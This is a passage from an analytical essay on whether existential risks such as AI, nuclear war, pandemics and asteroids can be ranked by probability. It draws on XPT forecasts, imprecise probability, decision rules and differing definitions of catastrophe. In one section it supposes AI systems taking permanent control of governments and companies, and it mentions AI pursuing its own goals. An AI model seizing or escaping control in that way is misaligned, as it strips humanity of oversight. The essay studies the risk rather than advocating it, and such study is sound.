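They accept the asteroid estimates and concede that training improves forecasts of geopolitical events. They would trust someone with a good record of predicting AI milestones, such as scores on realistic tests, to predict further ones. They also see nothing wrong in principle with giving a probability to a unique event, and they describe the lack of past cases as a matter of degree.

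Narayanan and Kapoor object to using forecasts to justify public policy. They think a government that restricts the open release of AI models owes the people and companies it burdens reasons that they could not reasonably reject, and that a forecaster's hunch is not such a reason. They don't object to forecasting as research, or to a company using forecasts in its own decisions. A private foundation could therefore accept everything in their essay and still use the XPT's figures to divide its budget.

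The essay is less careful about what governments should do. It rejects restrictions on AI development as "likely to increase x-risk", which compares the probability of catastrophe with the restrictions to the probability without them. Comparing one danger under two policies may be easier than comparing two dangers, and Keynes allowed for something similar when two bodies of evidence differ by a single fact. But the forecast would still need a basis, and there are no past cases of AI extinction or tested theories of it under either policy. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) groups AI with electricity and the internet. That is also a choice of comparison class, though the paper doesn't draw a percentage from it.

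### How the errors arise

*Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, explains why careful people can reach such different estimates. The first reason is that every estimate of existential risk contains some invented numbers. The others are uninformative data, the lack of natural limits on a very small probability, anchoring on numbers that people have just seen, misplaced humility, long chains of reasoning, ordinary biases, and deference to well-known thinkers.

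Extrapolating to extinction can be unreliable even with plenty of data, as terrorism shows. Researchers compiled more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and found that the chance of an attack falls steadily as the number of deaths rises. titotal extended this trend to the whole human population and got a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from terrorism in 50 years, an estimate he advises against taking seriously. The observed trend covers about three orders of magnitude in deaths, and the extension covers seven more. The slope of the trend also varied between 1.5 and 3 during the period. Over seven orders of magnitude, that difference alone changes the estimate by a factor of about 30 billion.

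Misplaced humility can distort a ranking of dangers because people overestimate a danger more the less they know about it. An error that inflated every estimate by the same factor would leave the ranking unchanged. titotal gives the example of a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and feels it would be arrogant to give less than a 5% chance that Yellowstone will have a giant eruption within 50 years. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his 5% is about 700 times too high. Someone who reasons this way about every danger will be most accurate on asteroids, where the evidence is good, and least accurate where evidence is scarcest. AI could then top the list because people know least about it.

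Long chains of reasoning can instead make an estimate too low. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of survival at each of several stages. He probably went wrong by treating the stages as independent, when a candidate who survives one is more likely to survive the next. Carlsmith's calculation for AI avoids that mistake by using conditional probabilities, but a forecaster who sets each of them too low will still get a product that is much too low. A single-step estimate doesn't involve multiplying probabilities, so when the two kinds are compared, this error can affect one and not the other.

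titotal concludes that the estimates are too uncertain to be informative. His reasons support something weaker, which is that small differences between them mean little and that even large ones could come from uneven errors. They don't show that all large differences do.

### A correct number may not help

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. Several journalists objected to the figure. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complained that the figure sounded scientific but had no data behind it, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) said there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

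The economist Tim Harford went further in a column that October, *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026). He agrees that nobody knows how to produce a sensible estimate, but he also doubts that a sensible one would be much use. He retells a story about a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. The forecast might have been perfectly accurate and still not have shown them that the demand would be for laptops and game consoles. Similarly, P(doom), the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, does not indicate which disaster to prepare for or how to prevent it.

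This is a fair criticism of a bare percentage, especially when Ord's 1 in 10 might cover five different AI disasters. It is a weaker objection to comparing risks. The mainframe company needed to know what kind of machine to build, but a funder with three programmes also needs to know how much to spend on each. Harford complains that the AI industry has drawn attention away from nuclear war and pandemics. That complaint relies on a rough comparison, unless he means only that those dangers now get too little attention in absolute terms.

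Harford does not reject all forecasting. He describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems forecast disasters of many sizes, from a thousand deaths upward. People can check the forecasts of smaller disasters, and Harford thinks we might learn something from them about the larger ones.

### Acting without a number

Keynes wrote in 1937 that when we lack probabilities, the need to act still compels us to behave as if we had calculated them. We assume that the present will continue, trust current prices, and copy one another. He warned that opinions formed this way can change suddenly and violently. Narayanan and Kapoor have a related worry about risk forecasts, because later forecasters could gather around the XPT's published medians.

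The mathematician Timothy Gowers is a recent example of someone acting without an estimate. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular position, but he has joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He reasons that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average. This argument doesn't require knowing the level of risk, but it does rely on the 0.1% figure, which is no easier to justify.

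Cases like this refute the view that we should ignore a danger until somebody can measure it, but not Keynes's view, because a person can choose without comparing probabilities, as the walker does with the umbrella. Whim is a poor way to divide $10 million, but dividing it equally or by some other rule wouldn't show that one danger is more likely than another either.

People also infer "probably not" from "nobody knows". In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander named the mistake of concluding that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* adds that uncertainty lowers an estimate of the risk only if things go well by default. If avoiding disaster takes a precise and difficult effort, uncertainty about how events will unfold is a reason to worry more. This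 objection does not apply to Keynes's view, because if the AI probability has no order relative to the nuclear one, it isn't smaller, and leaving AI out of the table would be as unjustified as putting it at the top.

Narayanan and Kapoor propose that governments choose measures that suit a range of risk estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. A weakness of this rule is that it automatically excludes any costly measure that pays off only if the risk is substantial, so for such measures it has the same effect as an estimate near zero. A reader who commented on their essay asked why policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that those who want to restrict other people's freedom carry the burden of proof. But this is a political principle, and someone who thinks governments also owe protection to the people at risk could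 reject it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for past cases or a tested theory would also exclude most nuclear estimates. There is no past nuclear catastrophe to count and no theory that predicts when leaders will launch the weapons, so the superforecasters' figure is also a judgement, as is any figure for engineered pandemics. They could accept this, since they present asteroids as an exception among existential risks, and they could add that a government can justify arms control without citing a percentage. But they can't use the argument to rank AI below nuclear war unless they show that the nuclear estimates have better support. The objection doesn't affect Keynes, because the first example on his list was a war.

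## The view that only some comparisons hold

Keynes allowed that some dangers might be ranked and others not. Later philosophers and statisticians developed a theory, imprecise probability, that gives a test for which ones can be. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains, the theory represents a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions instead of a single one. A probability function gives every event a definite probability, in line with the usual rules. The set is like a committee whose members each have an exact opinion about everything, and you believe only what they all agree on.

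If *P* is the set, danger A is likelier than danger B when

*p*(A) > *p*(B) for every *p* in *P*

If even one member disagrees with the rest about which danger is more probable, the two dangers can't be ranked. Each danger also has a range of probabilities, from the lowest that any member gives it to the highest.

Suppose you have watched one coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and you know nothing about another. If you had to give a single probability of heads for each, you would probably say 50% for both, whereas a set of probabilities lets you say 50% for the first and anything from 0 to 100% for the second. People who prefer single numbers reply that they can also tell the coins apart, since one more toss would hardly change their opinion of the first coin but could change that of the second a lot. That is true, but a reader who sees only "50%" in a table can't tell which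 kind of coin it describes.

### Which rankings survive

Suppose the committee's probabilities of a catastrophe by 2100 run from 1% to 8% for nuclear weapons and from 0.5% to 12% for AI. The upper ends are the domain experts' medians from the XPT, and the lower ends are made up for illustration. These ranges rule out a ranking that every member shares, because the nuclear range lies inside the AI range. The member who gives AI 0.5% must consider a nuclear catastrophe more likely, at 1% or above, while the member who gives AI 12% must consider it less likely, at 8% or below.

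An asteroid catastrophe can be ranked below both an AI and a nuclear one. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND, estimates that an asteroid about 3 kilometres across hits the Earth once in roughly 10 million years, which is a chance of about 0.001% per century. Such an impact would cause devastation worldwide. Every member of the committee thinks an AI catastrophe is at least 500 times likelier than that, and a nuclear one at least 1,000 times likelier. Counting smaller asteroids wouldn't change the order. One about 300 metres across, which could devastate a country, hits about every 100,000 years. Even if every such impact killed a tenth of humanity, the chance would be about 0.1% per century, still below the committee's ranges for AI and nuclear catastrophe.

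Two probabilities can also be ranked when their ranges overlap. For a coin of unknown bias, the chance of heads on the first toss could be anything from 0 to 1, and so could the chance of heads on both of the first two tosses. But heads on both can't be likelier than heads on the first, because it includes heads on the first. In the same way, however little anyone knows about pandemics, one that kills at least half of humanity can't be likelier than one that kills at least a tenth.

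Dangers with no such logical connection can still keep their order if their probabilities rise and fall together. Here are three committee members, with two possible sets of opinions about AI:

| Member | Nuclear weapons | AI, if the two move together | AI, if they move in opposite directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1% | 1.5% | 12% |
| B | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| C | 8% | 12% | 1.5% |

AI has the same range in both columns, 1.5% to 12%. In the first column, all three members put AI above nuclear weapons, perhaps because they disagree about how well governments handle emergencies of any kind. In the second, member C disagrees with the others. A published table of ranges would look the same in both cases. Readers could tell them apart only if a survey reported how many people put each danger higher, which medians don't show.

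Requiring everyone to agree is also very strict when the members are real people. If all 169 XPT participants sat on the committee, one participant with unusual estimates could block a ranking that the other 168 accepted.

### Where the ranges come from

The test therefore depends on which probabilities belong in the set. Someone who cautiously includes every probability from 0 to 1 can never learn anything from evidence, because probabilities that start at 0 or 1 stay there and the rest still fill the whole range between them. A person who started with this set for AI catastrophe could never rank it even against an asteroid catastrophe.

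Including every published estimate isn't much better. According to Willis and colleagues, estimates of the chance of a nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80%. If "negligible" can mean less than 0.001%, nuclear weapons can no longer be ranked above asteroids either. Some estimates have to be left out, and there has to be a reason for the choice.

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) offer some reasons for this view in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*. They collected 67 claims about the probability of 13 kinds of hazard and graded ten methods for producing such claims. They graded each method on rigour (how well it uses the limited evidence), how well it handles uncertainty, accessibility (whether a small research group could apply it) and utility (whether the results help with policy and communication). The grades are their own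 informal judgements.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abstract arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very low | High |
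| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Averaged opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted opinions | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The abstract arguments include the doomsday argument, an estimate of how long humanity will last based on our place in its history. A fault tree breaks a disaster down into the failures that could lead to it and combines their probabilities. A Bayesian network does the same but allows the failures to depend on one another. In structured elicitation, experts explain their answers, consider other people's reasons and revise.

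Ord's table is one well-informed person's opinion. Most of the XPT was structured elicitation, but participants didn't have to give written reasons for its pathogen figures, so those are closer to an averaged opinion survey. The rows of the XPT table would therefore get different grades.

Every source on AI in the review relied on opinion, while researchers studying asteroids and pandemics could adapt existing scientific models. This is a good reason to give AI a wide range of probabilities, but using a model doesn't guarantee a narrow one. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the chance that laboratory research on influenza would cause a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, which combines the chance of a laboratory infection with the chance that safety measures then fail. The estimates differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

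The review also found that researchers keep citing weak estimates when better ones exist. Researchers studying existential risk widely quote R. W. Decker's 1990 figure for giant volcanic eruptions, although it is higher than most other estimates and volcanologists often consider it pessimistic. Beard and colleagues attribute some of the bad practice to researchers' concern for their reputations, because admitting uncertainty makes them look less credible and explaining their reasoning gives critics something to attack.

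They propose that researchers state their methods and uncertainty and, like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, use separate terms for likelihood and confidence. They also want more structured elicitation, especially for AI, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's reasons and answer again. The XPT later used similar methods, but its two groups' estimates barely converged. Better elicitation may show how wide a range of estimates should be without narrowing it.

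### An eruption is not yet a catastrophe

In a published reply, *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute split the probability into two parts:

*P*(existential catastrophe) = *P*₁ × *P*₂

Here *P*₁ is the probability of the initial event, such as a nuclear war, and *P*₂ is the probability that this event leads to the collapse of civilisation or something worse. The two need separate research, because *P*₂ depends on how well the survivors cope.

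This matters for ranking supervolcanoes against AI. Willis and colleagues put the annual chance of a supereruption at 6.7 in 100,000, or about 0.67% per century. If every supereruption were a catastrophe, the two risks couldn't be ranked, because 0.67% is inside the AI range of 0.5% to 12%. But 0.67% is only *P*₁, which has to be multiplied by the share of supereruptions that would kill more than a tenth of humanity. If that share is below about three quarters, the chance of a catastrophe is under 0.5% and AI ranks higher throughout its range. The asteroid comparison didn't need this step, because asteroids would rank lower than AI even if every large impact were a catastrophe.

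Baum also argued that the easier a method is to use, the worse its results tend to be. The grades mostly fit this pattern, although weighted opinions do badly on everything. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accepted in *Existential Risk Assessment* that there is a trade-off between rigour and accessibility, but replied that the field could easily improve both.

Baum also argued that only some decisions require a probability. A government choosing between two ways to prevent the same war may need to know which works better, but not how likely the war is. A funder dividing money between AI and nuclear policy would find it harder to decide without estimating how likely each catastrophe is.

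### RAND's assessment

The United States government faced this problem after Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022. The law required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of catastrophic risks over the next 30 years. RAND's study for them covers AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and comets, and supervolcanoes.

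Willis and colleagues assessed six risks but decided not to make probabilities their main result. They thought the evidence on many of the risks was too thin, and that consulting experts wouldn't solve this for very new or poorly understood dangers. They also thought the risks came from such different processes that comparing them by probability would "submerge more information than it would reveal". Instead they asked the same questions about each risk, including how it might unfold, what harm it would do and how good the evidence is.

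The study does not assess these risks on a common scale. It gives frequencies for asteroids and supervolcanoes, reports the enormous range of published estimates for nuclear war, and calls the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain". For pandemics, it finds strong evidence that natural outbreaks will increase but little evidence about laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens. It also warns against treating low confidence as low probability, because low confidence means that the current understanding could easily change in either direction.

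RAND bases its recommended responses on the quality of the evidence. It advises governments to prepare detailed plans for risks they understand well enough, fund research on the others, and keep adapting where the uncertainty won't go away. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't cover how much to spend on each risk. RAND could also make more use of its numbers. By its own figures, supereruptions are about 670 times as frequent as large asteroid impacts, which is useful to know even without a figure for AI.

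### Choosing without a ranking

A foundation with $10 million to give away this year can't wait for the probability ranges to narrow. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on risk assessment, points out that doing nothing is also an option, so people have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities whenever they can't avoid a choice. The ranges would be of little use to the foundation if they only gave it an excuse to delay.

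*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several rules for choosing when probabilities are given as ranges. Under one of them, called Γ-maximin, you judge each option by its worst case, which is the lowest expected gain that any member of the committee would calculate, and choose the option for which this is highest.

Troffaes applies the rules to six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. One bet pays 2.35 whatever happens. Another pays 3 for heads and 2 for tails, so its expected payoff is between 2.28 and 2.70. Someone following the worst-case rule takes the fixed 2.35, giving up as much as 0.35 in expected payoff to avoid a possible shortfall of 0.07.

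Suppose $10 million would remove a thousandth of either the nuclear risk or the AI risk. With the ranges above, the nuclear grant cuts the chance of catastrophe by between 0.001 and 0.008 percentage points, and the AI grant by between 0.0005 and 0.012. Under the worst-case rule, the nuclear grant is the better choice, even if the top of the AI range were 50%.

The answer also depends on whether the foundation looks at the reduction in risk or the total risk left over. If it looks at the total left over, and one committee member puts the risk from nuclear weapons at 8% and from AI at 12%, that member's estimates are the worst case. Under those estimates the AI grant removes more risk, so the same rule now funds AI, although nobody's beliefs have changed.

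Another rule, maximality, rejects an option only if every member of the committee prefers the same alternative to it. This rules out both doing nothing and a grant that would remove a thousandth of the asteroid risk. The nuclear grant, the AI grant and an even split remain. In the coin example, four of the six bets remain. Troffaes notes as an advantage that more definite beliefs never lengthen the list of acceptable options. But the rule often doesn't settle the decision. The foundation still has to choose between AI and nuclear work for some other reason, such as which field its staff know better, and it can't claim that the probabilities required its choice.

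Maximality can also go wrong when decisions come one at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, with two bets on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. On its own, each bet has an expected value anywhere between a loss of $10 and a gain of $15, so the rule allows you to refuse it. But if you refuse both, you miss a certain profit of $5. The philosophers Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele defend rules that merely permit refusing both, and they point out that a rule which forbids it has strange results in other cases. A foundation that knows both offers are coming can avoid the problem by treating them as one decision, because every member of the committee would rather take both bets than neither.

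## What counts as a catastrophe, by when, and in what unit

Before the foundation can use any of these rules, it has to decide what it wants to prevent. The death toll alone reverses the superforecasters' ranking of AI and nuclear weapons for 2100, and the XPT also asked about 2030 and 2050. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute give these medians:

| Event | By | AI: superforecasters | Nuclear: superforecasters | AI: AI experts | Nuclear: nuclear experts |
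| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.35% | 1% |
| Catastrophe | 2050 | 0.73% | 1.83% | 5% | 3.4% |
| Catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 4% | 12% | 8% |
| Extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Extinction | 2050 | 0.03% | 0.01% | 1.1% | 0.12% |
| Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | 3% | 0.55% |

The superforecasters think nuclear weapons are more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by every date, but the ratio falls from 50 for 2030 to less than 2 for 2100. They think nuclear weapons are ten times as likely as AI to cause human extinction by 2030, but that AI is three times as likely as nuclear weapons to do so by 2050 and five times as likely by 2100.

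The experts' medians also cross, but at a different point. Their median probability of a catastrophe by 2030 is higher for nuclear weapons than for AI, but by 2050 it is higher for AI. For extinction by 2030, the two medians are equal. This crossing is weaker evidence because different people gave the nuclear and AI forecasts.

### Why the order can change

The rules of probability allow the ranking of two dangers to change when the event changes. A forecaster would contradict herself if she thought extinction more likely than a catastrophe, or a catastrophe by 2030 more likely than one by 2050, since in each pair the second event includes the first. The medians contain no such contradiction.

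The threshold matters because the dangers differ in how often a catastrophe would go on to kill everyone. Those shares, about 18% for AI and 2% for nuclear weapons on the superforecasters' medians for 2100, more than make up for the lower chance of an AI catastrophe:

(2.13 / 4) × (17.8 / 1.85) ≈ 5

Participants gave some reasons for the difference in their written arguments. A war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and nobody would have much reason to bomb the Arctic tundra or a remote Pacific island. The war would kill everyone only if it caused a severe nuclear winter, in which soot blocks sunlight and harvests fail, and participants disagreed about whether even a global exchange would do that. Some argued that an AI would likewise have little incentive to hunt down millions of people in remote places. Others replied that an AI might kill those people without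 targeting them, by using up resources that all humans need or making the planet uninhabitable.

The date also matters because the superforecasters' annual risk estimates change much more over time for AI than for nuclear weapons. Their figures for a nuclear catastrophe imply a risk of about 0.06% a year until 2030, 0.07% a year from then until 2050, and 0.04% a year after that. Their AI figures imply about 0.001%, 0.04% and 0.03% a year over the same periods. These rates are rough because they come from subtracting one median from another. Nuclear weapons already exist, but in 2022 the forecasters evidently thought that AI able to kill hundreds of millions of people was unlikely to arrive within eight years.

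Among the 78 superforecasters who answered a survey after the tournament, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 had been 0.225%. It rose to 1% when they assumed that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070, and to 3% for extinction by 2200 under the same assumption. The AI experts' corresponding medians were 2%, 6% and 7%. A forecaster who came to expect such AI sooner could therefore rank AI higher among the risks without changing her mind about how dangerous it would be.

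The share of catastrophes that end in extinction also rises with time. For AI it goes from 1% in 2030 to 4% in 2050 and 18% in 2100, which makes sense if later systems are more capable. For nuclear weapons it rises about ninefold, from 0.2% to 1.9%, which is harder to explain because the superforecasters expected only about 6% more warheads in 2040 than in 2024. People may be bad at choosing among numbers as small as 1 in 100,000. If so, the forecast that nuclear weapons are ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030 deserves less trust than the forecast that they are twice as likely to cause a catastrophe by 2100.

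Comparing forecasts with different end dates can also hide how much forecasters disagree. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, points out that Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% for AI killing everyone within ten years is over three times what the AI experts gave for the whole century. But the experts gave only 1.1% for 2050, so Hubinger's figure is more than nine times theirs, even though his forecast ends in 2036.

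### Three thresholds in 2008

Whether natural or engineered pandemics rank as the greater risk also depends on how many deaths count as a catastrophe. The XPT superforecasters put the chance of a natural pathogen killing a tenth of humanity at 1%, against 0.8% for an engineered one, but they thought an engineered pathogen was more than five times as likely to cause extinction.

An older survey shows such reversals more clearly because it used three thresholds. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked people at a conference in Oxford for their best guesses about disasters before 2100. The medians for four of the dangers were:

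| Danger | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

When the risks are ranked by estimated probability, natural pandemics come first and AI last at a threshold of a million deaths, and the two swap places at extinction. Between those thresholds, nuclear war and engineered pandemics share first place.

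The probabilities in the AI row hardly fall from left to right, and the medians for a billion deaths and for extinction are the same. Many respondents probably imagined a superintelligent AI that either stays harmless or kills everyone. A natural pandemic can be almost any size, so each step up in deaths removes most of the probability.

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that readers should take the results with a grain of salt. They left out blank answers, although some may have meant zero. This could distort the ranking, because someone who thought superintelligent AI was impossible might have skipped that line, while hardly anybody would have thought war was impossible. The survey also asked about total deaths from all such events for AI and nuclear war, but only about deaths in the single biggest pandemic. Deaths from several smaller nuclear wars could therefore be added together to pass a million,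 but one pandemic had to kill that many by itself. This mismatch matters less as the threshold rises, and for extinction it makes almost no difference.

### A million deaths or 800 million

People also use the word "catastrophic" for events of very different sizes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. For each of 24 AI risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Assuming no new safeguards, the experts' average probability of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

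The XPT's AI experts gave 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030. Before concluding that experts had become sixty times more worried in three years, one should compare the definitions:

| | XPT | Delphi study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths needed | More than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million | More than 1 million |
| Enough without any deaths | Nothing | More than $100 billion in losses, or harm to rights, democracy or privacy on the scale of a civilisation |
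| What each question covers | AI as a whole | One of 24 AI risks |
| Figure reported | Median | Mean |

The Delphi threshold for deaths is 800 times lower, and an outcome can count as catastrophic without killing anyone. The experts gave false information a 12.8% chance of catastrophic results, and it is hard to believe that most of that probability is for outcomes with a million deaths. A few very high answers also raise a mean more than a median. AI advanced a great deal between 2022 and 2025, so some of the gap could reflect a real change of opinion, but we can't tell how much from the two studies.

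Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that much depends on the scale. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test showed that some AI risks already cause more damage than that each year. Under the original threshold, those risks would already have counted as catastrophes. They also doubt that the different harms at each level are equally severe. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule, which their scale groups with one million deaths, may belong with 100 million.

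A reader cannot add up the 18 probabilities to find the chance of any AI catastrophe. An AI that helps somebody build a bioweapon could count as both a dangerous-capabilities risk and a weapons risk, and the same failure of government could make several of the risks worse.

The influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968 and COVID-19 would all count as catastrophes under the Delphi study's definition, since each killed roughly a million people or more. At a rate of four in 108 years, the chance of at least one in any five-year period is about 17%, which is within the range of the study's five most severe AI risks (12.8% to 21.5%). None of these pandemics meets the XPT's definition, because none killed a tenth of humanity. Setting the Delphi study's 21.5% for AI against the XPT's 1.8% for pathogens would therefore compare an event that might be smaller than COVID-19 with one far larger than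 the 1918 influenza.

Lowering the threshold raises the AI figure a lot here, though it barely changed the figure in 2008. The two surveys use different thresholds and also count different dangers as "AI". Sandberg and Bostrom asked about superintelligent AI, whereas the Delphi study also covers false information, unemployment and the environmental impact of computing.

Some definitions set an even lower threshold. In July, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, defined as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. This threshold may be sensible for a court, but a reader could learn almost nothing about the XPT's question from the probability of such harm.

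Personal estimates have the same problem. Axios notes that "doom" means extinction to some people and a wider range of outcomes to others. In Anderson's article, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" with AI, and Elon Musk gives a 20% chance of "annihilation". Amodei's number is higher, but he could still think extinction is less likely than Musk does.

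### Losing control without anyone dying

Suppose that by 2060 AI systems run the world's governments and companies, people can't take back control, and the population is still growing. This wouldn't count as a catastrophe under the XPT's definition, but under Ord's it could be one of the worst in history if it permanently closed off what humanity might have achieved. The Delphi study, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, falls somewhere in between. Its 24 risks include the loss of human agency, in which people hand over key decisions to AI and may end up less able to shape their own lives, but experts had to fit any such outcome into a scale designed for harms such as deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy.

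Nuclear war and pandemics have no obvious counterpart. They could also do permanent damage without killing everyone, but they would normally do it by killing a great many people first. A researcher who wanted to approximate Ord's definition for these two dangers could ask about a higher death toll, say 70% of humanity, on the theory that civilisation might never recover from such a loss. That wouldn't work for AI, because the death toll in this scenario is zero. (There are partial exceptions. One state might use a nuclear monopoly to rule the others, or a government might never give up the emergency powers it took in a pandemic.)

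A table that counts only deaths therefore leaves out more of what people fear from AI than of what they fear from pandemics or nuclear war. Ord's wider definition includes those other harms, which may help explain why AI is so much further ahead of nuclear war in his table than in the superforecasters' extinction figures.

The choice of definition depends on what a person values, so better forecasting can't settle it. Counting deaths makes sense for someone who mainly wants to protect the people alive today, and Ord's definition makes sense for someone who cares most about the very long run. Two such people could agree on the probability of every possible future and still rank the dangers differently.

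### Years of healthy life

In October 2026 the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health used another unit, the disability-adjusted life-year (DALY), which is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. If someone who would have lived in good health to 80 dies at 60, that is 20 DALYs. COVID-19 caused about 500 million DALYs.

The Commission ranked threats by "amenable" DALYs rather than total harm, according to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*. Amenable DALYs are the gap between a plausible best and a plausible worst scenario for each threat from 2025 to 2100. Suppose one disease would cause 10 billion DALYs at best and 12 billion at worst, and another would cause none at best and 5 billion at worst. The first does more harm in either scenario, but the second ranks higher because policy can change 5 billion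 of its DALYs, compared with 2 billion for the first.

*Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) lists obesity first, with 23.1 billion, and includes poor diet and lack of exercise in that category. Low educational attainment and income inequality come next, and the list also includes natural pandemics and conventional war. Obesity appears in none of the other tables, and it involves no single event that a forecaster could call a catastrophe.

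Dockrill warns against adding the totals, because the Commission calculated each one separately. A man might lose 20 years of life to a heart attack that removing any one of smoking, obesity or high blood pressure would have prevented. Each threat's total would include all 20 years, so adding them would give 60, although he lost only 20. The separate totals still help someone choose which problem to tackle first, but the order may then change, because solving one problem also removes part of the others.

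The Commission grouped two of its 17 threats separately because they could cause extinction this century: nuclear war followed by famine, and malicious AI, including AI that helps people make biological weapons. It left out asteroids and supervolcanoes as too unlikely. It also left out mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because nobody has made them and it is too early to quantify the danger. As far as anyone knows, nobody has made an AI that can cause extinction either, but published numbers were available for AI.

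Anderson traces those numbers to the XPT, whose superforecasters gave 0.38% for extinction from AI (0.4% in the Commission's report) and whose AI experts gave 3%. The odds in *The Lancet* are therefore the same forecasts, not new evidence. The Commission may also be using them to mean something different. XPT participants forecast extinction from AI by any route, and much of their debate was about systems that pursue goals of their own. If the Commission means only malicious use by people, the XPT's figures are too broad for its category.

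For a rough comparison with obesity in the same unit, suppose extinction would take an average of 40 healthy years from each of 8 billion people, or 320 billion DALYs in all. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, the expected loss from AI is about 1.2 billion DALYs. At the AI experts' 3%, it is 9.6 billion, still less than half the figure for obesity, even if policy could remove the whole risk. AI would come first only if its chance of causing extinction exceeded about 7%. This calculation leaves out everyone who would have been born later, whose lost lives many people who worry about extinction consider most of the loss.

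The choice of unit can also reverse AI and nuclear war. Instead of asking how likely each is to pass some threshold, one can ask what share of humanity each would kill on average. Let *f* be the average share killed in a catastrophe that stops short of extinction, and assume it is the same for both dangers. With the superforecasters' medians for 2100, the expected shares are

AI: 0.38% + 1.75% × *f*

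nuclear weapons: 0.074% + 3.93% × *f*

The first term in each line is for extinction, which kills everyone, and the second is for the remaining chance of a catastrophe. The two expected death tolls are equal when *f* is about 14%. If catastrophes short of extinction kill 11% of humanity on average, AI has the higher expected death toll, and if they kill 30%, nuclear weapons do. The XPT's definition requires only that *f* be more than 10%.

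## How unequal the evidence is

The comparison of expected deaths puts 0.38% for AI and 0.074% for nuclear weapons into the same formula, although forecasters based the two numbers on very different evidence. Historians have recorded epidemics for centuries, and one country has used nuclear weapons in war, within a single week. For AI, forecasters rely on analogies and on arguments about how more capable systems would behave.

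### Which past cases count

Suppose a doctor wants to know the chance that a 50-year-old patient will live to 80. The patient is a woman, a Scot, a former smoker and a keen swimmer, and the share of people who reach 80 differs between these groups. The doctor can look up the share for each group, but the statistics don't determine which group to use. Picking the narrowest group doesn't help, because with enough details it contains only the patient, and nobody yet knows whether she will reach 80. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

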